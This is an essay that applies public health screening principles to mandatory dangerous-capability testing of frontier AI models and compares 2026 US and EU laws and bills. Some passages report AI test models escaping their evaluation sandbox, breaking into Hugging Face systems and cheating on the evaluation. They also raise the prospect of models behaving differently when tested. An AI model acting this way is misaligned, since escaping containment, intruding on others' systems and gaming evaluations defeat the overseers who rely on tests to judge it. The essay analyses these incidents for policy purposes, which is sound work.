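# When mandatory dangerous-capability screening of AI models is justified by public health criteria

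## The public health criteria and what an AI screen would test

Screening means testing a whole defined group for a condition that most members do not have, to find the few who need a response. Laboratories test blood from newborn babies' heels for rare inherited diseases, and blood banks test every donation for HIV. People in public health have argued since about 1950 over when such programmes are worth running. Most of them now start from ten principles that Max Wilson, a medical officer at Britain's Ministry of Health, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist, wrote for the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1968.

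Several proposals would do something similar for artificial intelligence. They would require developers to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help someone cause catastrophic harm, for instance by assisting work on a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. They usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used in training or by the size of the developer. Such a rule is a form of screening, and can fairly be called "capability screening", because it covers every model in the class, whether or not anyone has a specific reason to suspect it. There seems to be no published attempt to apply Wilson and Jungner's principles to an AI mandate, so applying them means arguing by analogy, and the analogy fails in a few places.

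### Screening and diagnosis

In screening, the health service offers a test that nobody requested, whereas a patient with a cough goes to a doctor and asks for help. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* (Cornel, Rigter and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the defining difference. The laboratory assay is often identical in both settings. According to the World Health Organization's *Screening Donated Blood for Transfusion-Transmissible Infections* (2009), the settings differ in the reason for testing, the population, the interpretation of the result and the action that follows. A clinician pursuing a diagnosis repeats and varies the tests over time, while a blood bank may discard a donation because of one result.

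Most people in a screening programme have nothing to gain from it, because they don't have the disease it looks for. *Wilson and Jungner Revisited* (Schnabel-Besson, Mütze and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 99.9% of screened newborns have none of the target diseases. It also quotes a maxim of the field that begins "All screening programs do harm; some do good as well" and adds that a few of these do more good than harm at a reasonable cost. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises Britain's health service on screening, concludes in *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026) that screening needs stronger evidence than many other kinds of care, and that a promising test is not enough by itself.

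Investigating one AI model after an incident or a tip-off resembles diagnosis, and it needs much less justification than a statute that covers every model in a class. The line between diagnosis and screening is less clear for AI than in medicine, though. A model trained with more computing power than any before it is already under a sort of suspicion, and a mandate restricted to such models resembles what doctors call targeted screening, which covers only people at high risk. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* set slightly different thresholds for targeted programmes because randomised trials may be impracticable or unethical in some high-risk groups. The committee still expects trials where they are feasible.

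### The ten principles

Wilson and Jungner's principles summarize debates among people who ran or planned mass testing. Schielen (2025), in *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization's Public Health Paper-34*, traces most of the list to American publications of the preceding fifteen years, including a 1955 set of ten criteria, eight of which resemble the final ones. Wilson presented the list at an Oxford colloquium in 1965 and, Schielen estimates, wrote nearly all of the 1968 monograph.

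| Wilson and Jungner's principle, in paraphrase | Counterpart for capability screening |
|---|---|
| 1. The condition is an important health problem. | The capability could materially help cause catastrophic harm. It may be rare among models and still qualify. |
| 2. Doctors have an accepted treatment. | Developers or governments have a safeguard that lowers the risk, such as a misuse filter, restricted access or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). |
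| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist. | Enough skilled evaluators and secure test sites exist to confirm a flag, and enough staff to put safeguards in place. |
| 4. The condition has a recognisable latent or early stage. | Testers can detect the capability before anyone uses it for harm, and preferably before release. |
| 5. A suitable test exists. | A test separates models that have the dangerous ability from models that lack it. |
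| 6. The population finds the test acceptable. | Developers can live with the cost, the delay and the exposure of trade secrets, and the public can live with the hazards of the testing itself. |
| 7. Doctors understand how the condition develops from latent to declared disease. | Researchers understand how an ability in a model turns into harm in the world, in whose hands and past which obstacles. |
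| 8. Doctors agree on whom to treat as patients. | Regulators and developers have agreed in advance which result triggers which safeguard. |
| 9. The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, is in balance with medical spending as a whole. | The cost of testing, delay and safeguards is in balance with what the same effort would buy elsewhere in security. |
| 10. Case-finding continues and is not a single project. | Testers return to a model when new tools, methods or further training change what it can do. |

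A condition can be rare and still meet the first principle. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless a child starts a special diet soon after birth, affects between one and five babies in 10,000. Wilson and Jungner, in a passage that Cornel and colleagues quote, wrote that it is "extremely uncommon but warrants screening on account of the very serious consequences". An advocate of AI mandates can make the same argument about a capability that one model in fifty might have.

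The seventh principle is harder to satisfy. Nobody has observed a dangerous capability progress from a test score to a catastrophe, so its "natural history" is mostly conjecture. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Schnabel-Besson and colleagues found a recurring complaint in the literature that doctors cannot describe a rare disease properly until they screen for it. Before screening, they see the severe cases and overestimate how bad the disease usually is. Screening then reveals mild and even harmless variants, and nobody is sure whom to treat.

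Screening can show how common a condition is, as it did for severe combined immunodeficiency, in which a baby lacks working T cells and dies without treatment. King and Hammarström (2017), in *Newborn Screening for Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases*, report an earlier estimate of one case in 100,000 births. American programmes then tested more than three million infants and found one in 58,000. An AI regulator could argue from this that not knowing how many models are dangerous is a reason to begin testing. The argument has some force, but doctors already knew that an early transplant greatly improved these babies' chances, so screening could help the babies it identified even if the estimated frequency was wrong. An AI screening mandate would not have this advantage if it started without a working safeguard.

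### What the revisions added

Later authors rewrote the list many times. *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* (Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2008) collected more than 50 versions and drew out ten newer criteria, including a defined target population, quality assurance, an evaluation planned from the outset, scientific evidence that the programme works, and overall benefits that outweigh the harm. *Consolidated principles for screening based on a systematic review and consensus process* (Dobrow, Hagens and colleagues, 2018) condensed 367 distinct principles from 41 published sets to 12, which a small international panel of screening experts then rated. Principles about running a programme, rather than about the disease, the test or the treatment, make up three of Wilson and Jungner's ten, 46% of the collected principles and half of the final 12.

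This shift of attention matters a good deal for AI, where most of the public argument is about whether the tests are any good. A health service can have an accurate test for a serious disease and still run a programme that leaves people worse off. The 20 criteria in the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme* therefore include evidence from high-quality randomised trials that the programme as a whole reduces death or illness. The benefits must also outweigh the harms, which the committee lists as overdiagnosis, overtreatment, false positives, false reassurance, uncertain findings and complications. AI debates tend to leave out false reassurance. A developer or customer who takes a clean result to mean that a model is safe may drop useful precautions.

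Read literally, the demand for trials would rule out any AI mandate, because no government can randomise enough developers to testing or no testing, and the outcome of interest is hopefully too rare to count. In Dobrow and colleagues' looser wording, high-quality evidence should indicate that benefit exceeds harm, or ongoing studies should be addressing the matter. An AI mandate could in principle meet that standard by combining evidence from trials of the separate steps, laboratory experiments, decision models and the record of comparable programmes. This evidence would be weaker than a trial of the whole programme, so the mandate it justifies should be correspondingly more modest.

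Under two other UK National Screening Committee criteria, cost-effective ways of preventing the condition should already be in place as far as practicable, and planners should have considered every other way of managing it. For biological weapons, one alternative is to have companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. The United States published a framework for this in 2023, but *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory essay from the think tank CSIS, describes the revision due in August 2025 as still unfinished in 2026. A screening committee would probably want to know why that work was late before approving anything more elaborate. The unfinished revision would still be a poor reason to reject model testing outright, since DNA checks do nothing about cyberattacks.

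None of these lists works as a decision procedure. Andermann and colleagues cite the complaint that every country professes to follow the ten principles, but there is no generally accepted way to use them as objective decision tools. Schnabel-Besson and colleagues report that the typical pilot study sequencing newborns' genes tests for close to 500 gene-disease pairs, and that the studies agree on only about 50. Two careful people could apply the table above to the same AI bill and reach opposite verdicts, though they could at least identify which row they disagreed about.

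### What the test measures

Four quantities describe how well a screening test performs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags. Specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears. The base rate is the share of all screened models that are dangerous. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and it falls as the base rate falls. When nearly every model is harmless, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones.

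Measuring any of this requires a reference standard, the best available measure of the truth, for checking the quicker test. Blood services use confirmatory assays. To find out whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the equivalent would be a real attempt, which nobody is allowed to make, so researchers use controlled studies of harmless substitute tasks instead.

How much harm a missed case or a false alarm does depends on what the programme is for. Schielen reproduces a set of considerations from 1957 that Wilson and Jungner mostly left out of their ten criteria. One is that when a programme looks for healthy people, such as recruits for the armed services or applicants for life insurance, a missed case is a serious error and a false alarm may not be. Another is that misses do less damage when a repeat test will come soon and the disease neither spreads nor progresses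 quickly. Testing AI models before release is likewise a search for healthy ones. Repeating the test after release is no use for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot take the release back. This is a reason to accept more false alarms for open-weight models than for models that stay on the developer's own servers. However, false alarms in AI can still do considerable harm, because holding back a widely useful model deprives many people of its benefits, while rejecting one insurance applicant costs an insurer little.

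The screening test is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. CSIS considers an impressive skill a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An evaluation should therefore specify the harmful outcome, the actor, the resources the actor already has, and the bottleneck the model removes. It should also specify the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise, the human and physical obstacles that remain, and any help the same capability gives defenders.

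Suppose the threat is that someone without laboratory training produces a dangerous virus. That person lacks materials, equipment, practical skill and a workable plan, and a language model can most directly supply the plan. To test whether it does, evaluators recruit non-experts and ask them to write a laboratory protocol for a virus that is safe to study. Half use the model and the internet, and the other half use only the internet. Graders who do not know who had the model judge which protocols would work. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much better people do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. CSIS describes a study of roughly this type in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

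A number like that becomes a screening test result only if someone has fixed a threshold beforehand, such as an odds ratio or a share of feasible protocols, above which the model counts as positive and a named safeguard follows. The UK National Screening Committee expects planners to know how test values are distributed in the target population and to agree on a cut-off. Both are difficult for AI. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, further training or computing time. A negative result therefore applies only to the level of effort used.

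Human studies are slow. A cheaper screen would question the model directly, for example with a virology exam, and treat its score as a marker. Medicine often uses such markers. The newborn test for severe combined immunodeficiency counts small circles of DNA that new T cells leave behind, and a low count has many causes, including premature birth and Down's syndrome. King and Hammarström give a rate of one in 7,300 for all clinically relevant shortages of T cells, about eight times the rate of the disease the programme was looking for.

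### Three ways a flag can mislead

A flagged model may lack the ability and have scored well because it saw the questions during training or cheated. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The break-in was fairly convincing evidence of cybersecurity capability, even though the resulting score would have been worthless as a measure of performance on the set tasks.

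Other models have the ability but give people no real uplift, because the main obstacle is something else. The protocol study measured only writing. CSIS reports that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure, though the trial used models from mid-2025 and its result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Uplift also depends on who uses the model. In August 2026 researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 that worked. These researchers were experts with a laboratory, specially tuned models and synthetic DNA. Flagging such a system as dangerous could be correct for a well-equipped group but a false alarm for a lone amateur, so "dangerous" has to be defined for a specific actor.

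Overdiagnosis is different, because the test is right and the uplift is real. In medicine, as the UK National Screening Committee uses the word, it means finding a real condition that would never have harmed the person in their lifetime. The AI equivalent is flagging a model that could have helped someone do great damage, but that nobody would ever have used that way. Better questions and better human studies will not remove this error. Once the safeguard is on, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Medical researchers get round this problem by comparing large screened and unscreened populations, but AI has no such populations.

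Overdiagnosis in medicine can lead a patient with a harmless tumour to undergo surgery for nothing. The AI equivalent is a safeguard on a model that nobody would have misused. It may block honest biologists' questions or slow access for people who defend computer networks, and CSIS warns against the slower access in particular. These losses are real, but most are reversible. A widely used model also has so many users that it is harder to assume nobody would ever have misused it than to assume a slow-growing tumour would have stayed harmless. Overdiagnosis seems a better argument for light safeguards that developers can lift again than against testing.

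### Why compulsion needs more than the ten principles

Wilson and Jungner had in mind programmes that benefit the person tested, and most such programmes let people decline. The UK National Screening Committee says planners should not consider a programme further if the person screened has no prospect of benefiting. An AI mandate fails that condition because its purpose is to protect third parties, while the developer pays for the tests and bears the delay. The developer may benefit, for example from early warning of a liability, but nobody proposes mandates for that reason. The ten principles can therefore show that testing is worthwhile, but not that a government may force it on an unwilling developer.

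*Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) sets five conditions for overriding liberty, privacy and similar values in the name of public health. Effectiveness means that the infringement will probably protect the public. Proportionality means that the probable benefits outweigh the values infringed, counting every bad effect. Necessity requires officials to look for a less troubling way to reach the same goal. Whoever favours coercion bears the burden of proof, but a good-faith belief with supportable reasons is enough, and they need not try the gentler way first. Least infringement limits how far the measure goes. For example, officials should disclose only the confidential information they need to, and only to those who need it. Public justification requires officials to explain the infringement to the people it affects.

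Coercing people for their own good is very hard to defend in a liberal democracy, as Childress and colleagues stress, but society may use coercion to stop someone from imposing serious risks on others. A developer that releases a model with dangerous capabilities imposes such risks, if the capabilities are real. The case for AI mandates therefore starts out stronger than the case for most medical compulsion.

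The conditions give priority to selective programmes over universal ones and to voluntary programmes over mandatory ones, provided that these would achieve the goal. Some developers already test their own models, so the case for a mandate has to rest on those that don't test, test badly or withhold the results. In the OpenAI episode, the company was already testing. By one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been exploiting shared infrastructure to cheat weeks earlier, and OpenAI patched the immediate holes and carried on. This is a stronger argument for outside supervision of how developers run their tests than for a simple duty to run them.

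Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, object that necessity and least infringement are the same condition, since a measure is necessary, in the intended sense, exactly when no less burdensome measure would achieve the goal. They also observe that the condition compares only equally effective policies. Voluntary AI testing infringes less than a mandate but very likely catches fewer dangerous models, because careless developers are the ones who stay out. The condition therefore can't settle the choice between them, which depends instead on proportionality, and so on estimates of how much more a mandate would catch and what burdens it would impose. Allen and Selgelid add that the condition fits cases where officials will choose a single measure for a single goal. It does not rule out using both model testing and checks on DNA orders.

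Childress and colleagues judged that early calls for compulsory HIV testing of pregnant women failed all five conditions. Researchers then established that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission from mother to child. Having an effective response was enough to shift the argument towards some type of screening programme, although people still disputed whether it should be mandatory. If AI is similar, the case for mandatory screening depends at least as much on whether safeguards work as on whether tests do.

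### Donated blood as a precedent

Childress and colleagues call mandatory screening of donated blood, organs, sperm and ova "easily justified". The World Health Organization recommends that every country test every blood donation for HIV, hepatitis B, hepatitis C and syphilis. Staff quarantine each unit until the results arrive, then discard it unless every test is clear. The donor usually has no symptoms, the patient cannot inspect the blood, and blood from a donor with HIV infects the recipient about 95% of the time. Discarding the unit removes the danger completely, with the loss of one bag of blood.

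This resembles an AI mandate much more closely than mammography does. The requirement applies to a product before it reaches other people, and nobody has to undergo treatment. Holding a model back until the tests are complete corresponds to quarantine.

Blood screening and AI screening differ most in the consequences of a false positive. The World Health Organization advises laboratories without good quality systems to discard a unit of blood after a single reactive result. Better laboratories repeat the test twice and release the unit if both repeats are clear. Full confirmatory testing is used mainly to give the donor a reliable result. Wrongly blocking a frontier model is a greater loss than wrongly discarding a unit of blood, so a regulator should not block one on a single unconfirmed flag. A flag should lead to confirmatory testing and, if confirmed, to a safeguard in proportion to the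 danger.

Even for donated blood, the list of compulsory tests is short. The World Health Organization says that decisions to screen for malaria and Chagas disease should depend on local evidence. It advises against routine testing for one hepatitis B marker, the core antibody, partly because many positive results do not reflect infection and good donations would be wasted. An AI mandate that followed this approach would require screening for only a few named capabilities, each supported by separate evidence.

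Blood tests also miss some infections, because a newly infected donor's blood can infect others during a window period before the test can detect the infection. For HIV, antibodies appear about three weeks after infection, while tests for the virus's genetic material detect it after 7 to 11 days. Capability evaluations have a similar window, of unknown length, when a model has an ability that nobody has yet worked out how to elicit.

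### Where the analogy fails

There are few frontier models, almost by definition. Researchers estimated the base rate for newborn screening from three million infants, but no regulator will ever have that many frontier models, and probably not even three hundred in any one year. Evaluators will have to estimate a screen's sensitivity from a handful of dangerous cases or from artificial ones. With so few models, however, they could give each one the long work-up that medicine reserves for patients who have already tested positive. Health services screen with quick, cheap tests because they must test everybody.

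The risks are also correlated. An infected unit of blood that passes screening harms one recipient or a few, while a dangerous model that passes reaches all of its users at once. When developers build models by similar methods and check them with the same evaluations, a test that misses one dangerous model is likely to miss others. Screening is usually judged by weighing the cases it catches against the false alarms it raises. That approach assumes that errors are spread thinly over a large population, but errors in screening AI models may occur together.

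AI capabilities may also change faster than a screening rule can be adopted. Researchers first described the immunodeficiency test for newborns as a mass screen in 2005, and it still worked more than a decade later, when most American babies were getting it, because the disease had not changed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, as CSIS notes. A threshold that a legislature debates for a year may be out of date when it takes effect, and so may the trial that supported it. Wilson and Jungner's tenth principle, that case-finding should continue, was good practice in 1968, but an AI screen would be almost meaningless without it.

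Finally, a model, unlike a virus, might react to being tested, if it can tell a test from ordinary use and performs differently in the two. Developers certainly can react, by training against any evaluation they know about. The testing can also do damage, as it did to Hugging Face, which makes it harder to meet the UK National Screening Committee's requirement that a test be "safe". A blood service can publish exactly how its assay works without harm, but AI evaluators may have to keep part of their method secret from developers and perhaps out of the models' training data. That secrecy is hard to reconcile with the public justification that Childress and colleagues demand of anyone who uses compulsion, though they allow officials to withhold some information for a time in rare cases, such as serious national security concerns.

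## What the laws and bills would require

As of early December 2026, no American law required AI developers to let outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires a yearly third-party audit, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own plan and made the required disclosures, and doesn't have to test the models for dangerous capabilities.

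An earlier version of California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, would have required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". The change of definition makes screening harder because testers can look for a capability in a model, but they can't identify catastrophic risk by testing the model alone. That risk also depends on who uses the model, which safeguards surround it and how well the rest of the world can defend itself. The Massachusetts and federal bills of 2026 also use catastrophic risk as their central term.

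The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires a form of screening, which developers carry out themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also run its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

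The US federal government has formally relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare nevertheless called the result a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

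### The proposals of 2026

Massachusetts is the state closest to requiring outside tests. On 24 July 2026 its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to have their models independently reviewed for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, calls this requirement a first for a US state. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

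The provision may not become law. The House had passed its own version of the bill, without frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). They were still negotiating on 3 December. The bill fails if the chambers have not agreed by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

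The Massachusetts Senate's *Amendment S.3228* (2026) is the version that passed, and its AI provisions are in Section 164. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment printed the day before, spells out an evaluation duty with the same main features. The two texts differ, so No. 3224 is a guide to how such a scheme would work, not the final wording.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would have private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department assess the largest developers at least every six months. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House with four colleagues from both parties.

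OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint would make government evaluation mandatory without giving the government a veto, while Anthropic's framework includes a power to block. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. It would require independent testing before a system is used or deployed and would ban the most dangerous systems.

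| Text | Covered | Who tests, and when | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | No outside test | Whatever the developer's own framework provides |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Leading developers | A third party audits compliance once a year | The audit reports a failure to comply |
| EU AI Act (law) | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer; the European Commission may also test | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
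| US executive order, June 2026 | The most advanced models | The government, up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Nothing compulsory under the order |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (in conference) | Large developers' frontier models | Independent evaluators, at least every 120 days | Publication, with no power to halt |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Licensed private assessors, at least every six months | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
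| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Frontier models | The government, compulsorily | No veto |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Frontier models | Testing backed by government authority | A power to block |
| AI Threat Prevention Act (proposal) | AI systems that pose cyber, weapons or control risks | Independent testers, before use or deployment | A ban on the most dangerous systems |

A legal text can meet or fail four of the ten principles fairly directly: agreement on whom to treat, adequate facilities, acceptability, and testing that continues over time. The choice of whom to screen comes before any of these.

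### Which models the bills reach

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. A large developer is one that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Only a very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, needs the licensed assessment, which is the part of the bill that most resembles screening.

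Revenue is an odd test for danger because a company that gives its models away may earn very little, yet it cannot withdraw a model once the weights are public. The test counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so it can still cover developers owned by larger companies. But an independent laboratory with little revenue could spend $10 billion on open-weight models without ever needing a licensed assessor.

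The FRONTIER Act probably excludes specialized systems as well. It covers models with broad training data that are designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model trained on genomes, like those researchers used in August 2026 to design working viruses that infect bacteria, is unlikely to fit that description. Leaving such systems out may be reasonable, since their users need laboratories and expertise, but it means a clean record under the act would show little about biological design tools.

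The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The bill would require the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Those advances let developers build a given capability with less computing power, which seems to be a reason to lower the compute threshold. An Under Secretary who found a dangerous model just below the threshold would have to ask Congress to lower it. Computing power may be a poor basis for selecting models, and letting the threshold move only upward makes selection errors harder to correct.

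Massachusetts Senate No. 3224 would require a developer's risk report to cover models used only internally if their capabilities materially exceed those of any model the developer has released. It would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would also cover risks from internal use. Both bills therefore go further than blood screening, which checks whether a product is safe to hand over. The wider scope has some justification, because OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face from an internal evaluation.

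### No agreed definition of a positive result

Wilson and Jungner's eighth principle, agreement on whom to treat, calls for stating which result triggers which response. Neither of the two detailed bills does this.

Senate No. 3224 would require developers to publish a risk report every 180 days covering their models' capabilities, the threats they track, the safeguards they have installed and the risk that remains. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. The evaluator must then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, review the developer's reasoning and redactions, and state any disagreement. The evaluator must also consider how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes risks harder to monitor. These reports could be very informative, but the bill doesn't name any test, score or threshold, so two evaluators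 could assess the same model and write reports that nobody could compare.

The FRONTIER Act does set a standard, requiring a very large developer to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Screening committees apply a similar test when they assess whether a programme's benefits exceed its harms, but they do so once for a whole programme, using years of data. Under the bill, a private assessor would have to make this judgment for each developer, with no record of catastrophes from which to estimate a probability.

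Unlike a bare capability test, a standard of this kind could pass a very capable model with strong safeguards, which avoids some of the unnecessary restriction that overdiagnosis would cause. But large benefits can also excuse large risks. If a model were expected to produce hundreds of billions of dollars in economic gains, an assessor who applied the definition literally might accept a noticeable chance of a disaster that killed several hundred people. Most public health officials would want a ceiling on the risk as well as a weighing of risks against benefits, and the bill doesn't set a ceiling.

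Its definition of catastrophic risk is more precise. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. For weapons, the model must provide "assistance that is not publicly available". The definition also excludes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Applying it therefore requires a comparison much like the one in an uplift study.

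The wording is unclear about teaching, though. A model might give a novice only published information, but also choose the right papers, explain them and correct the novice's mistakes. A developer could argue that all the information was public, and an assessor could reply that the tutoring was not. The assessor would probably be right, but the regulations should settle the question before it reaches court.

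The FRONTIER Act lets developers below the top tier set their own risk thresholds, much as if each hospital chose its own blood-sugar level for diagnosing diabetes. A developer's framework must identify the thresholds "utilized by such developer" and describe how the developer assesses its models against them. An annual audit would then check that the developer had used the thresholds it chose.

This vagueness is understandable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that reliable evaluations remain notoriously difficult to construct, and that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. A legislature that wrote a virology score into a statute would probably need to change it within a year. The FRONTIER Act leaves minimum requirements for assessments to regulations, due 180 days after enactment, and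 makes applicants for a licence submit their benchmarks and methods for approval. If the regulations named a few capabilities and the evidence that would count as a positive result, the scheme could later meet Wilson and Jungner's eighth principle. Senate No. 3224 directs the state attorney general to write standards for evaluators' qualifications, which would do less to meet that principle.

### What would happen to a flagged model

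In Massachusetts the response to a bad finding is publication. The evaluator must publish a version of its report, with only limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering it to the developer. In medical terms, the programme would tell patients and everyone else the result but offer no treatment. Publicity might still lead a customer to choose another supplier, an insurer to raise its price, or a developer that expected an embarrassing report to fix the problem first. It would work least well on a developer that doesn't care about its reputation.

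Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. Within 14 days, the developer must tell the assessor what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must also file a summary with the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. A developer that misses these steps may face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't list declining to make the corrections as a violation, but it allows regulations on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

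If the assessor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. Violating an order can bring penalties of $10 million a day and, if the violation is wilful, up to ten years in prison.

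This part of the bill does well on the condition of least infringement that Childress and colleagues set for public health compulsion. The Secretary could restrict a model without shutting it down, by limiting an order to particular users, uses or channels of access, or by having it last only until specified safeguards are in place. Each order must state what would end it.

The weak point is the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. One Secretary could find that almost every capable model with weak safeguards qualifies, while another could wait for evidence of a plot. Under the narrower reading, the assessor could give advice about most flagged models, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power on them. These models would have a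 real capability and an inadequate safeguard, but no one would be known to be about to misuse them. Screening programmes exist to deal with such cases, because they look for a condition before it does harm.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, provides a more graduated response. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, regulators could throttle a model's capabilities, limit access, suspend operations or order a complete shutdown, depending on the severity of the threat. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve model weights and other records for investigators. Combining these graduated responses with regular testing would come closer to an agreed treatment policy than either bill does alone. It would still need rules for which test result leads to which response, and separate evidence that each response works.

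The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any part of the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration that gave this reason could not use export controls, which the Commerce Department used on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Federal action would be more predictable for developers, and the public would at least know which official was responsible.

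Mandates that block or ban models need the clearest thresholds, because a wrong test result does the most harm there. Anthropic's framework and the AI Threat Prevention Act therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than the Massachusetts provision. A rather poor test can be acceptable for a mandate that only requires publishing the findings, but not for a ban, because readers can dispute a published report.

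### Repeat testing, and testing in time

Ongoing testing is the strongest part of both detailed bills. The Massachusetts bill would require an evaluation at least every 120 days. The FRONTIER Act would require a report at least every six months. It would also require a supplementary report within seven days if the assessor concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance after a new capability emerges. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial modification to a model. An assessor whose methods become obsolete would lose its licence. Few medical screening programmes have requirements this strict, though most diseases change more slowly than AI models.

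Wilson and Jungner's fourth principle, applied to AI, favours testing before release, but neither Senate No. 3224 nor the FRONTIER Act would require developers to wait for the independent evaluation before releasing a model. A very large developer could release a model the day after one assessment, and the next regular report might be six months away. Developers would have to publish their own risk assessments by the release date, which helps, but the independent evaluation could still come after release. That delay is tolerable for a model kept on the developer's own servers, but not for an open-weight model.

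Massachusetts has a smaller mismatch. It would require risk reports every 180 days and evaluations every 120, and each evaluation would have to review the latest report. If the first evaluation took place 30 days after a report was published, the next could fall on day 150, when the evaluator would review a five-month-old report due to be replaced a month later. The evaluator would still examine the current models, so the main problem would be wasted effort. The conferees could fix this by setting the same interval for both duties.

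Among the American proposals, the AI Threat Prevention Act deals with the timing problem most directly, by requiring tests before a system is used or deployed. That also makes it the most open to complaints about delay. A compromise would be to require tests before release only for open-weight models and models with large jumps in capability, and to test all others on a regular schedule. Testing would then delay only the releases for which a later result would be least useful.

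### Who would do the testing, and who would pay

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that the auditors may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint on this point, arguing that its list of obligations is really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" because severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and other central requirements rely on methods and documents that do not yet exist.

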